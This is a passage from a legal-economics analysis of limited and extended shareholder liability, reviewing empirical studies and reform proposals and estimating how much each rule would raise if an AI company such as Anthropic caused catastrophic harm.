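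Hansmann and Kraakman's argument depends on investors demanding such a premium, but these figures do not show whether the insurers took fewer risks because of it.

### Canadian income trusts

A more recent change had clearer effects on investors. Canadian income trusts were publicly traded trusts that owned businesses, such as restaurants, transport companies and oil producers. Their investors had unlimited liability until the provinces passed laws removing it. Because the law changed for all the trusts in a province at once, differences between cautious and reckless founders are less likely to distort the comparison than in California. The study covered 70 trusts, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020).

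Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2021) found that limited liability led institutions to own more of the trusts. The trusts raised more outside money, invested more, became more profitable and took more risk. Their prices also rose around the legal changes. The effects were stronger for energy trusts, which need more capital and may face larger liabilities.

This is the best evidence here that unlimited liability can discourage investment, although the trusts' units had traded before the change. It also suggests that liability affects conduct, since risk increased after the change. But profits rose too, so some of the projects that unlimited liability had prevented were probably worth doing. The change covered debts of every kind, and unlimited liability for torts alone might have discouraged less investment.

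### Parent companies and toxic emissions

The federal Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up land they have contaminated. Until 1998, some federal appeals courts held parent companies liable for a subsidiary's contamination more readily than others did. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter that year in *United States v. Bestfoods*, ruling that a parent was not liable merely because it controlled the subsidiary. The parent had to pay only if a court could pierce the subsidiary's corporate veil or if the parent had itself run the polluting facility.

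The ruling gave parent companies more protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others, where the law already favoured them. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses difference-in-differences to compare subsidiaries' toxic emissions in these areas before and after the ruling. Emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parent companies gained protection, relative to the other areas.

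Akey and Appel attribute the increase in the subsidiaries' pollution to lower spending on pollution control. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, gives the fall in production-related pollution control as 15 to 17 percent. Higher production does not seem to explain the increase, since Akey and Appel found no evidence that production changed or that companies moved it between plants.

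Less solvent subsidiaries accounted for the increase in emissions, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. Suppose a subsidiary has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of contamination, and equipment costing $2 million would remove that risk. If the subsidiary has $60 million of assets, it must pay for any cleanup itself, so the equipment saves its parent $5 million on average with or without the ruling. If it has only $10 million, the result depends on who pays the rest:

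| Rule for the subsidiary with $10 million | Expected saving to the parent | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent pays what the subsidiary cannot | $5 million | Yes |
| Parent can lose only the subsidiary | $1 million | No |

This is the most direct evidence that making shareholders pay for a company's harm changes how much harm it does. However, the shareholder in this study is a parent company, which can order the equipment itself. The study does not test whether thousands of small shareholders would have the same influence through the share price. It also concerns cleanup bills, many of them small enough for a parent to pay. An increase in emissions of 5 to 9 percent does not show how liability would affect the chance of a rare catastrophe.

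In an earlier draft, Akey and Appel (2018) reported that the ruling also raised share prices in the most exposed parent companies, by over 1 percent more than overall market movements would explain. The final version lowered that draft's estimate of a 10 percent rise in emissions, so the draft's share-price figure also deserves some caution. Still, share prices moved after this ruling, whereas no movement was detectable in California. This may be because by 1998 the claims were large and plaintiffs had been collecting on them.

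### Small firms in hazardous industries

Companies can also respond to liability by handing dangerous work to other firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that make people ill many years after exposure. A large manufacturer that expects claims for such illnesses can stop doing the dangerous task and buy the product from a small independent firm. By the time workers fall ill, the small firm may have few assets or have closed.

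Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether this happened in a wide range of hazardous industries after liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They linked the changes to a substantial increase in small corporations entering risky sectors, and concluded that companies were probably separating dangerous work from their other assets. They did not observe why each new firm was formed, and small firms can enter an industry for many other reasons.

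*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of pollution, only partly supports their conclusion. It compared states that made polluters strictly liable for contamination with states that did not. After allowing for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted strict liability, it found that the rule made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms, which the rule affected less because they could not pay large claims, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

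Pro rata shareholder liability would reach a parent with a thinly funded subsidiary, but it would do much less when a large company shifts dangerous work to an independent supplier. The supplier's owners would be liable but might have little money, and the large company would owe nothing unless it held stock in the supplier.

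## Capped, controller and priced alternatives

Under pro rata liability, courts would have to collect unlimited sums from large numbers of shareholders, many of whom had no say in what the company did. Later authors have tried to avoid this by capping the sum, holding only the people in control liable, or collecting the money before anything goes wrong.

### Capped liability for large financial firms

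The financial crisis of 2008 revived interest in double liability. *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions* (Romano, Enriques and Macey, 2020) proposes a new version for banks and other firms whose failure could bring down the financial system. Governments tend to rescue such firms, and the rescues usually leave shareholders with something. Even the rescue of the insurer AIG, which shareholders challenged in court as too harsh, left its stock with some value. Shareholders can therefore profit from risks that taxpayers partly bear.

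Pro rata liability for torts would not fix this, because most of the harm from a bank's collapse is financial loss that courts do not compensate. Suppose a failing bank cannot pay a carmaker what it owes, the carmaker cuts its orders, and one of its suppliers goes bankrupt. The supplier probably has no claim against the bank.

The old double liability rule would not work either, because par value now has little to do with what a share is worth. In August 2019 a Goldman Sachs share cost $201.68 and had a par value of one cent. Romano and colleagues start instead from the average market price over a year that ends one month before the government steps in, so the final slump hardly reduces the charge. They then adjust it for DebtRank, an estimate of how much of the financial system, by value, the firm's distress would harm. Put together, their rules give:

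charge = *N* × *P* × (1 + *D*) × (*m*/12) × (1 − *e*/*r*)

Here *N* is the number of shares, *P* is the average price, *D* is the DebtRank score between 0 and 1, and *m* is the number of months in the final year that the investor held the shares. *r* is the capital the regulator requires, and *e* is any capital the firm holds beyond that. A firm with twice the required capital would have ordinary limited liability.

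Suppose a bank has an average share price of $50 and a DebtRank of 0.6. It must hold 8 percent capital but holds 10 percent. The full charge is $80 a share, and the extra capital cuts it by a quarter to $60. An investor who held 1,000 shares all year owes $60,000. An investor who sold them after three months owes $15,000, and the buyer owes $45,000.

Because the charge is time-weighted, an investor who sells a week before the collapse avoids only about 2 percent of it. The discount for capital addresses Grundfest's objection that companies would replace shares with other securities, since a bank that borrowed more would increase its shareholders' liability. The charge falls due when an official liquidation begins or government help exceeds a small threshold, so victims and regulators do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

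Romano and colleagues calculate the charge inconsistently. Their calculations multiply by 1 + *D*, but they also say that an investor would face five times as much liability per dollar at a bank with a score of 0.5 as at one with a score of 0.1. That ratio is correct only if they multiply by *D* alone. With 1 + *D*, it is about 1.4. In the example, using *D* alone would reduce the charge from $60 to $22.50 a share.

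Romano and colleagues prefer a cap partly because banks also benefit people who are not their customers or owners. In their example, a bank has an even chance of surviving. If it survives, it earns $70 for its owners and brings $40 of benefits to others. If it fails, it does $100 of harm. Society gains $5 on average, but owners who had to pay for all the harm would lose $15 on average and would close the bank. This is a reason to charge some firms less than the full harm, but it does not show that the share price is the right limit. Romano and colleagues concede that their cap would not produce ideal deterrence, and they aim only to offset the encouragement that shareholders get from expecting a rescue.

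A fixed maximum should also be easier to insure, but the charge would fall due in a financial crisis, when insurers and investors may be failing too. The proposal deals with evasion better within the United States than outside it. If a rich owner puts shares in a penniless friend's name and the friend reports it, the owner must pay triple the charge and the friend keeps two-thirds of that payment. On a $160 charge, the friend would get $320. For foreign shareholders, Romano and colleagues cite the growth of international arbitration, which is little help against an investor who never agreed to arbitrate.

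Peter Conti-Brown's *Elective Shareholder Liability* (2012) proposed letting the shareholders of a firm that might need a bailout choose between having the firm hold capital of 15 to 20 percent and accepting unlimited pro rata liability for the cost of any bailout. He expected a market to develop in contracts that would cover this liability, and thought the contracts' prices would show how likely investors considered a bailout.

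Romano and colleagues object that shareholders could not estimate the cost of a bailout beforehand, because politicians decide it during a crisis. That uncertainty would make the contracts hard to price, but it is a weaker objection to giving shareholders the choice, because those who dislike the uncertainty can hold more capital instead. If most of them did, the proposal would in practice be a stricter capital requirement.

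In 2019 Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra suggested varying the cap with the shareholder's influence. An investor with more than 5 percent of a bank would be liable for up to twice the par value of the shares. One with 2 to 5 percent could either accept liability up to par value or give up voting rights. Romano and colleagues reply that investors would stay below the thresholds.

### Liability for controlling shareholders

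Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposes making any shareholder with the capacity to control the company liable for the whole shortfall, and exempting small shareholders. If two shareholders had that capacity, they would be jointly and severally liable, and one who paid everything could recover a share from the other.

A majority shareholder would always count as having control. For smaller holdings, a court would consider who else owned shares and who could choose the directors. The American Law Institute, a body that drafts influential summaries of the law, presumes that a shareholder with more than 25 percent has control. A pension fund with 8 percent would not count as having control merely because its votes had once decided a director's election.

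Mendelson's rule would have mattered in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of the manufacturer, Dow Corning, and their current and former officers and directors filled its board. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995, and courts refused to pierce the corporate veil and hold the two parents liable. Under the rule, both would have been liable for everything Dow Corning could not pay. Witnesses in one case valued Dow Chemical at $8 billion to $9 billion. Critics have questioned the science behind the claims, but Mendelson regards that as a problem for tort law to solve directly.

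Mendelson argues that pro rata liability is too lenient on controllers, because they get more out of a company than their share of the dividends. A parent might, for example, use a subsidiary's losses to reduce its own taxes. Suppose a controller with 51 percent of a company is considering a project that would earn the company $100 million and give the controller a further $20 million. Whether the project is worthwhile depends on the expected harm that the company could not pay for:

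| Expected unpaid harm | Net benefit to society | Controller's net gain under pro rata liability | Controller's net gain under controller liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 million | −$10 million | $4.7 million | −$59 million |
| $80 million | $40 million | $30.2 million | −$9 million |

Under pro rata liability the controller goes ahead with the project in both cases, even where it does more harm than good, but under controller liability the controller turns it down in both, even where it would benefit society.

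Mendelson recognises that the rule could discourage useful projects, but expects this mainly where the company cannot buy insurance. If it can insure the $80 million risk at a fair price, all the shareholders share the premium and the controller again gains $30.2 million. But insurance would also make the bad project profitable for the controller again. The company would pay $130 million for cover, the controller would gain $4.7 million, and the minority shareholders would lose $14.7 million. The victims would be compensated, but preventing the project would depend on the laws that protect minority shareholders.

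At a company with no controlling shareholder, no shareholder would owe anything. Mendelson replies that managers of such companies tend to be cautious because they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, and that pro rata liability would not collect much there either. The point about collection is fair, but as Verstein (2024) notes in *Incorporating Responsibility*, managers who fear bankruptcy have no extra reason to make an already ruinous accident less destructive.

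Investors might also struggle to tell whether they had the capacity to control a company. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that a lender with the capacity to influence a borrower's handling of hazardous waste could be liable for the cleanup. Lenders protested that they could not predict when the ruling would apply to them, and Congress overrode it in 1996. Mendelson considers the proposed rule narrower and easier to apply, but investors might react to it as the lenders did.

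### Controllers without shares

Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, finds Mendelson's analysis of controllers persuasive but expects them to avoid liability. An investor could exchange its shares for a loan that gave it a veto over important decisions and a return that rose with profits. It would then control the company without being a shareholder. Pension funds might also sell shares, or stop questioning managers, to avoid counting as controllers. Companies would then lose some of their most effective supervisors.

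LoPucki's proposed federal statute would extend liability to people who control a company by means other than shares, such as a loan. It requires actual control, so a pension fund that had the power to influence a company but never used it would not be liable. The person in control at the time of the wrongful act would pay, even if the injury came later. If a company buried toxic waste under one owner and people fell ill under the next, the first owner would be liable.

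The statute would also deal with Grundfest's foreign shareholders. Anyone who controlled a company doing business in the United States would have to accept the authority of American courts. Those who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the country, and the United States would impose diplomatic sanctions on governments that shielded them. LoPucki expects one lawsuit to be enough in most cases.

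Exclusion from the American market is a threat to a company that depends on American customers, and it does not require a foreign court's help. But a controller will pay no more to avoid exclusion than access to that market is worth. A controller who owes $6 billion and expects to earn $3 billion from future American business would do better to leave. Actual control is also harder to prove than ownership, because a controller can give instructions privately through a director or lender.

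### Liability for top officers

Glynn doubts that legislatures would ever make shareholders liable, since states had spent two decades extending limited liability to new kinds of business. He would hold a company's top officers liable instead. The chief executive would personally owe whatever the company could not pay its tort victims. A division head with the final say over part of the business would be liable for torts in that part, and so would an outsider who in practice did an officer's job. Directors, junior managers and ordinary shareholders would owe nothing. Courts could adopt the rule without new legislation by extending the principle that makes employers liable for their employees' torts.

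This rule would also cover companies without a controlling shareholder, since every company has someone in charge. Glynn argues that top officers are best placed to reduce risks because they run the business day to day. They also set its prices and buy its insurance, and would want the company to hold enough money so that claims don't reach their own property.

Hansmann and Kraakman predicted that careful people would refuse such jobs. Glynn replies that executives are now highly paid, change companies easily, and receive pay that rewards risk-taking, all of which should offset some of the extra caution. The reply is reasonable for accidents a company can insure against, but not for an uninsurable disaster costing billions.

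### Paying for limited liability in advance

Simkovic sees limited liability as a kind of insurance that the public gives investors without charging a premium. He would let each company choose between paying an annual charge for limited liability and doing without it. At first, companies of similar size would pay similar amounts, so dangerous companies would tend to pay and safe ones to decline. Regulators usually know less about an industry's risks than the industry does, so these choices would help them decide what to investigate and how to change the charge.

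Suppose 90 out of 100 paint manufacturers pay the charge, but only 10 out of 100 software companies do. Regulators would raise the price for paint manufacturers and lower it for software companies, aiming for prices at which about half of each group would pay. A paint manufacturer would gain little by declining just to look safe, because it would bear the full risk of unlimited liability itself but share any price cut with 99 competitors. This reasoning is weaker in an industry with three or four companies, where each company's choice noticeably affects the price it will pay later.

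The charge also gives companies a reason to become safer. In the earlier example, a $200 million precaution would remove a 1 percent chance of $30 billion in damage, but under limited liability it would save the owners only $100 million. Suppose the company faces the same risk, and the same cost of removing it, every year. If it takes the precaution, it can give up limited liability and stop paying the charge. A charge of more than $100 million a year would therefore make the precaution worth buying.

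A company's choice whether to pay for limited liability reveals its risk only if giving up that protection exposes someone who can pay. A company with judgment-proof shareholders could avoid the charge by giving up protection they didn't need, and regulators might conclude that the company was safe. Simkovic admits that courts would not collect everything from shareholders, but thinks even a modest charge would be better than charging nothing, as now.

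*Of Equitable Liability* (Valaquenta, 2026) proposes that private underwriters set the price of limited liability. Shareholders would keep it by buying certificates and renewing them regularly. The certificates would cover whatever part of the legally compensable harm the company, its insurers and any public compensation fund cannot pay.

For the company in the example, *H* is $30 billion and *A* is $10 billion, so the underwriters would have to cover $20 billion. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, a fair premium would be $0.20 for each of the company's billion shares, plus the underwriters' costs. Under pro rata liability, investors who expected to pay would deduct the same $0.20 from the share price. But with certificates the money would come from an underwriter's reserves, so no one would have to pursue the shareholders. If the premium rose, the public would also learn that underwriters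 thought the company was becoming more dangerous.

Underwriters who can pay $20 billion would be hard to find. They may refuse to cover the companies that could do the most damage, or charge so much that few investors want the shares. Valaquenta models both a lack of cover and "equity-premium death spirals", but its model is theoretical and does not show how common they would be. Refusing cover would be useful if it stopped a business too dangerous to run, but it could also stop a worthwhile one whose risks were merely hard to measure.

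### Making the state pay

Verstein would make the state where a company is incorporated pay any injury damages that the company cannot. If a Delaware company owed an accident victim $100 and had only $50, Delaware would pay the other $50. Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from chartering companies, partly because it offers their owners limited liability, while the cost of uncompensated injuries falls on people everywhere. Verstein thinks a state that had to pay this cost would look for ways to reduce it. It might raise its fees, require insurance or annual safety audits, or make shareholders contribute.

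The proposal avoids the problem of collecting from shareholders. Verstein answers the objection that it would protect reckless owners by arguing that limited liability already does. The proposal also has a precedent in space law, where an international convention requires a country that launches an object into space to pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if a private company owns the object.

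A state could usually afford the unpaid debts of small businesses, which Verstein expects to be the most common case. He calculates that a $1 billion bill would cost Delaware about $1,000 per resident. At that rate, the $20 billion shortfall in the example, roughly ten years of the state's income from chartering, would cost about $20,000 per resident. If a $100 billion company caused $1 trillion of harm, the bill would be nearly $900,000 per resident, and Delaware would be judgment-proof too.

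Incentives are also less direct than under controller liability. The state's taxpayers would bear the loss, but they do not run the company. The rule would therefore make companies safer only if state officials could recognise the dangerous ones and were willing to risk losing the fees they pay. A company that disliked its state's new requirements could reincorporate in a more lenient state or abroad.

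### What each proposal would raise

To compare the proposals, suppose the company in the example causes its $30 billion disaster, leaving a $20 billion shortfall. One investor controls it with 30 percent of its shares and has $12 billion of other property. Small investors own the rest, and a receiver can collect half of what they owe. The chief executive has $200 million.

| Rule | Raised to cover the shortfall | Who gains most from preventing the disaster | Likely way to evade it |
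|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata liability | $13 billion | The controller and other solvent shareholders | Move shares to people whom courts cannot reach |
| Liability capped at $10 a share | $6.5 billion | The same people, but they gain less | The same |
| Controller liability (Mendelson, LoPucki) | $12 billion | The controller | Hide control or divide it up |
| Officer liability (Glynn) | $0.2 billion | The chief executive | Appoint someone with little to lose |
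| Charge for limited liability (Simkovic) | Nothing directly, but the government collects charges beforehand | Owners, if the charge is high enough | Decline protection and keep shares out of reach |
| Certificates (Valaquenta) | $20 billion, if underwriters can pay | Owners, if premiums fall when the company becomes safer | Buy from an underwriter with too little money |
| State liability (Verstein) | $20 billion, if the state can pay | The state of incorporation | Incorporate abroad |

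Whether pro rata or controller liability would raise more depends on the controller's wealth. If all of it were in the company's shares, controller liability would raise nothing, while pro rata liability would still raise $7 billion from the other shareholders. If the controller had more than $13 billion of other property, the controller alone would pay more than all the shareholders together would under pro rata liability.

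The evidence on incentives favours making controllers liable. The studies of polluting subsidiaries and New England bank presidents both found that people who could give orders behaved differently when they had more to lose. There is no comparable evidence for certificates or state liability, and both would provide their $20 billion only if the payer had the money. In the larger example, the $900 billion shortfall is 45 times what Trout estimates commercial insurers would cover for one company.

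A legislature could also combine two of these rules, charging the controller first and dividing the remainder among the other shareholders. In the example, the controller would pay $12 billion and the others would owe $8 billion, or about $11 a share instead of $20. If the receiver collected half of the $8 billion, victims would get $16 billion in total, more than either rule would raise alone.

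## How much extended liability would add at AI firms

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its filings disclose enough about its owners and finances to estimate how much each form of extended liability would add at a real AI company.

### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. News reports valued the company at either $1.5 trillion or $1.1 trillion, depending on which shares they counted. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the higher figure includes options, unvested stock and convertible notes that may become shares later. The lower one counts existing shares, but 847 million of those belong to an Anthropic subsidiary that exists to give money away. Charging the subsidiary for Anthropic's debts would raise very little, because it would pay with Anthropic stock. Subtracting its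 shares and adding the extra shares the underwriters bought gives about 12.5 billion shares, worth $1.04 trillion.

Anthropic's largest outside owners are Amazon, with $161 billion of stock, and Google, with $147 billion (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Six other technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $16 billion in a private sale alongside the public offering. The seven founders each own between 237 and 241 million shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, and the seven stakes total $139 billion.

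Staff hold an estimated $232 billion in equity (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). This estimate may include options, unvested stock or the founders' shares, in which case outside investors own more than the calculations below assume. The remaining owners are more than 400 venture investors, none with over 5 percent, other institutions and the public. The public offering accounted for 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic 2026).

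Votes at Anthropic are distributed very differently from shares. Its *S-1/A-3*, the amended filing of November 2026, describes a single special share that gives a company formed by the founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. A separate trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Amazon, Google and the other technology companies hold stock with the same financial rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes.

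Investors paid roughly $250 billion into Anthropic, or $20 a share. That is a quarter of the company's $1.04 trillion market value, whereas paid-in capital was about half of equity at the banks in the Depression study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised before the public offering, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion. *Anthropic stock*, a page from Forge, a marketplace for private shares, gives a lower total of $118 billion up to June. The public offering and private sale brought in about another $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

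### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI is still private, so its value is less certain. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to a news report carried by Ubirata Online. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest target, already reduced, as $1.25 trillion.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said that Microsoft owned about 27 percent and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent, with staff and other investors holding the rest. Any shares sold since will have diluted those stakes. If each still owned a quarter, a second charge equal to an $852 billion valuation would cost each $213 billion. Microsoft has a large business outside OpenAI to pay from, but the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, which would probably be worthless by the time the charge was due.

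SpaceX took over Elon Musk's xAI in 2026 and went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Extended liability could add more at SpaceX than at Anthropic, depending on how SpaceX organises its AI business. Suppose it keeps the business in a subsidiary with $50 billion of assets, which causes $1 trillion of harm. Under limited liability, SpaceX can lose only the $50 billion. If SpaceX, as the subsidiary's shareholder, has to pay the rest, it owes another $950 billion, and its rockets and satellites could help pay it. A court would need to collect from only one company, and most of that company's property is in the United States.

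If SpaceX instead runs the AI business itself, the whole group is already exposed, so extended liability would add something only if it reached SpaceX's own shareholders. The largest is Musk, whose net worth Fore puts at $900 billion. Much of that is SpaceX stock, but he also has a large stake in Tesla.

### Calculating the added stake

The amount a rule adds depends on what each shareholder owes, what they have left after the disaster, and how much of it a court can collect:

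added stake = *c* × Σ min(*L*ᵢ, *W*ᵢ)

*L*ᵢ is the most that shareholder *i* can legally owe beyond the original investment, and *W*ᵢ is the value of the shareholder's other property that a court could reach after the disaster. The sum adds up the smaller of the two for every shareholder, and a receiver collects a fraction *c* of that total.

For example, a founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock would owe another $20 billion under a second charge equal to market value. Each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the offering. If the founder had no other property, *W*ᵢ would be $0.28 billion before tax, and the remaining $19.7 billion of the charge would be uncollectable.

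For *c*, the calculations below use the national banks' overall rate of 52 percent, with their 10th and 90th percentiles, 18 and 85 percent, as low and high values. These rates are fractions of *L*, so they already reflect shareholders who had no money. Multiplying them by a sum that is limited to what shareholders can pay partly counts their inability to pay twice, which makes the results somewhat too low. But an AI company's shareholders could be harder to collect from than a local bank's, which would make the results too high.

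### Par value, paid-in capital or market value

The old formula would add almost nothing. If Anthropic's shares had a par value of one cent, like Goldman Sachs's, a second charge at par would come to $125 million for the whole company, even if everyone paid. A modern version of double liability therefore has to choose another base, and the choice also affects who pays:

| Holder | What the holder paid | Average paid-in capital ($20 a share) | Market value ($83 a share) |
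|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering | $8,300 | $2,000 | $8,300 |
| Sound Ventures, a venture firm | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $7 billion |
| Amazon | $18 billion | $39 billion | $161 billion |
| One founder | Probably very little | $4.8 billion | $20 billion |

If each holder were charged based on what they paid for their shares, people who bought late would owe the most relative to their stakes. The founders, who have the most influence over safety, would owe almost nothing. Charging each share the average amount paid in per share avoids this, and is closer to the old rule, under which every share in a bank had the same par value.

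Market value better reflects what owners can gain from risky projects, but it changes quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day and $88.91 on the next. A second charge based on the closing price would have shrunk by about $100 billion in one day. A one-year average, which Romano and colleagues propose for banks, would be steadier.

Amazon also holds notes that can convert into another 1.55 billion Anthropic shares, worth $128 billion at $83 a share, but a limit on its ownership keeps it from converting them all at once. Until Amazon converts the notes, it benefits when the share price rises but would owe no assessment on them, so the definition of a shareholder matters a great deal. Amazon would even be a creditor of Anthropic for about $5 billion of unpaid principal. Grundfest predicted that companies would issue such securities to avoid unlimited liability, and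 these notes would have that effect, though they exist for other reasons.

### Three rules applied to Anthropic

The next table compares what Anthropic's owners would owe under three rules. The column for unlimited pro rata liability assumes a disaster that costs $16 trillion. Even if victims received the whole company at its full value of $1.04 trillion, the shortfall would be almost $15 trillion, or about $1,195 a share. The last column lists assumptions about the owners' other property.

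| Owners | Second charge on paid-in capital | Second charge on market value | Unlimited pro rata liability | Other property within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $39 billion | $161 billion | $2.3 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Google | $35 billion | $147 billion | $2.1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Six other technology companies | $4 billion | $16 billion | $0.2 trillion | Enough to pay in full |
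| Founders | $33 billion | $139 billion | $2.0 trillion | $2 billion |
| Staff | $50 billion | $209 billion | $3.0 trillion | $23 billion |
| Everyone else | $89 billion | $367 billion | $5.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The founders' $2 billion is what they received for the shares they sold. The staff's $23 billion assumes that they sold a tenth of their stock, the most Anthropic allowed on the first day of trading, and that the buyers now belong to "everyone else". The table assumes that this last group has other property worth five times its Anthropic stock. The figures for Amazon and Google are round numbers, meant to allow for a fall in the value of their businesses after such a disaster.

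Adding up the smaller amount for each group, and then applying the three collection rates, gives:

| Rule | Total owed | Within the owners' means | 18% collected | 52% collected | 85% collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second charge on paid-in capital | $250 billion | $192 billion | $35 billion | $100 billion | $163 billion |
| Second charge on market value | $1.04 trillion | $716 billion | $129 billion | $373 billion | $609 billion |
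| Unlimited pro rata liability, $16 trillion harm | $15 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

If owners paid 52 percent of the total they owed, as bank shareholders did, a charge on paid-in capital would raise $130 billion and a charge on market value would raise $540 billion. The same calculation doesn't work for unlimited liability, because owners would have to pay $7.8 trillion when they are assumed to have $4.1 trillion.

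The result for unlimited liability also depends heavily on how much other property "everyone else" is assumed to own. The owners could pay $2.6 trillion if that property were worth only as much as the group's Anthropic stock, and $5.9 trillion if it were worth ten times as much.

### Harms of $20 billion, $125 billion and $16 trillion

The $20 billion benchmark is Trout's estimate of the most insurers would cover for one company. The $16 trillion figure is the pandemic estimate that Friedman cites. Friedman also puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion.

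Extended liability would add nothing for a $20 billion harm, because Anthropic could pay for it out of cash. It could probably pay for a $125 billion harm too, although Friedman wrote in October 2025 that no AI firm was likely to be able to cover damage on the scale of Katrina or the pandemic. Anthropic had about $248 billion in cash after its public offering. It has promised to pay suppliers $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026, which would still leave $177 billion.

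This could change, because Anthropic plans to spend much of the money on computing. Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, and if it went bankrupt, suppliers would compete with victims for its assets. A smaller AI developer might be unable to pay even $20 billion, in which case its owners' liability would matter for a harm of that size.

Suppose Anthropic causes $500 billion of harm, and the scandal reduces the value of the business to $300 billion. The shortfall is $200 billion, or $16 a share, which is below both the $20 cap based on paid-in capital and the $83 cap based on market value. Shareholders would therefore owe the same amount under all three rules. At a collection rate of 52 percent, each rule would raise about $82 billion, and victims would recover 76 percent of their losses instead of 60 percent.

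But the owners would already have lost stock worth $1.04 trillion, more than twice the harm. For a disaster like this, extended liability would mainly help by compensating victims, since the owners already had ample financial reason to prevent it. This assumes that Anthropic carries out its dangerous work itself. If it put the work in a poorly funded subsidiary, the owners could lose far less, as in the SpaceX example.

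The owners' incentives fall short only when the harm exceeds the value of their stock. For harm between $1.04 trillion and about $1.3 trillion, owners again owe the same amount under all three rules, even if the company's full value remains available to pay victims. Liability based on paid-in capital reaches its limit at about $1.3 trillion, and liability based on market value reaches its limit at about $2.1 trillion. Under unlimited liability, owners pay more as the harm grows, until they run out of money.

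If the total cost is $16 trillion, owners with limited liability bear 6.5 percent of it. At a collection rate of 52 percent, a charge on paid-in capital raises their share to 7.1 percent, and a charge on market value raises it to 8.8 percent. Unlimited liability raises their share to about 20 percent.

Suppose Anthropic has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would remove it. The precaution would save the owners an average of $104 million a year under limited liability, $114 million with a charge on paid-in capital, and $141 million with a charge on market value, so they would not buy it in any of these cases. Under unlimited liability, it would save them $317 million, so they would buy it. But if receivers collected only 18 percent, it would save them $178 million, and they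 would not buy it.

### Owners who could not pay

Founders and staff own about a third of the stock, but most of their wealth is in that stock, so they have only 0.6 percent of the property that the calculation treats as within reach. On the assumptions above, extended liability could take at most another $280 million from a founder, about 1 percent of what the founder would already have lost.

The evidence on bank presidents is hard to apply to the founders of Anthropic. Presidents with more at stake took fewer risks, but the founders already have nearly all their wealth at stake. A larger penalty would change little for them unless they sold much of their stock and invested the money elsewhere. Selling would also pass the liability for those shares on to the buyers.

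The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. A charity that received the shares would owe the assessments on them. If it kept the shares and owned little else, it could pay no more than the founders could.

Venture funds also limit what victims can collect. Most are limited partnerships, so their investors can usually lose only what they have committed. A fund could use its other investments to pay an assessment, but a fund that exists only to hold Anthropic stock would have none. Under the BancoKentucky decision, a court could probably make the investors in such a fund pay the assessment, but it would have less basis for doing so with investors in a diversified fund.

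Investment managers raise a similar problem. Forge lists Baillie Gifford, a Scottish manager, among the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Such managers invest largely for clients. If the clients legally own the shares, the manager's property may be safe from an assessment, and victims would have to pursue clients in many countries.

Governments are also among the owners. Anthropic's funding announcement of September 2025 named GIC, which invests for Singapore, and the Qatar Investment Authority as investors. The U.S. Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity. Investing in a company would probably qualify, so immunity might not stop an American court from hearing the claim. Collecting would still be difficult, since the court could take only certain property in the United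 States and would need other countries' help to reach property abroad.

### Owners who could pay

Amazon and Google would owe 30 percent of a second charge on market value, but they account for 43 percent of what the owners could pay, and about half in the example of unlimited liability. Collecting from them would also cost little, because both have large businesses in the United States and a receiver would need only two claims.

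Amazon's and Google's wealth is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Lichtenberg. Sales through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google also sell AI models of their own. If a disaster ruined Anthropic, they could therefore lose a major customer and face restrictions on their own AI products. BancoKentucky, which held bank stocks, had a more severe form of the same problem.

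Amazon and Google also have almost no votes. They could still influence Anthropic through their contracts with it, which govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that suppliers' having these rights does not show that they have used them to pressure Anthropic. If extended liability put hundreds of billions of dollars of their own money at risk, Amazon and Google would have reason to demand safety conditions in the next contract.

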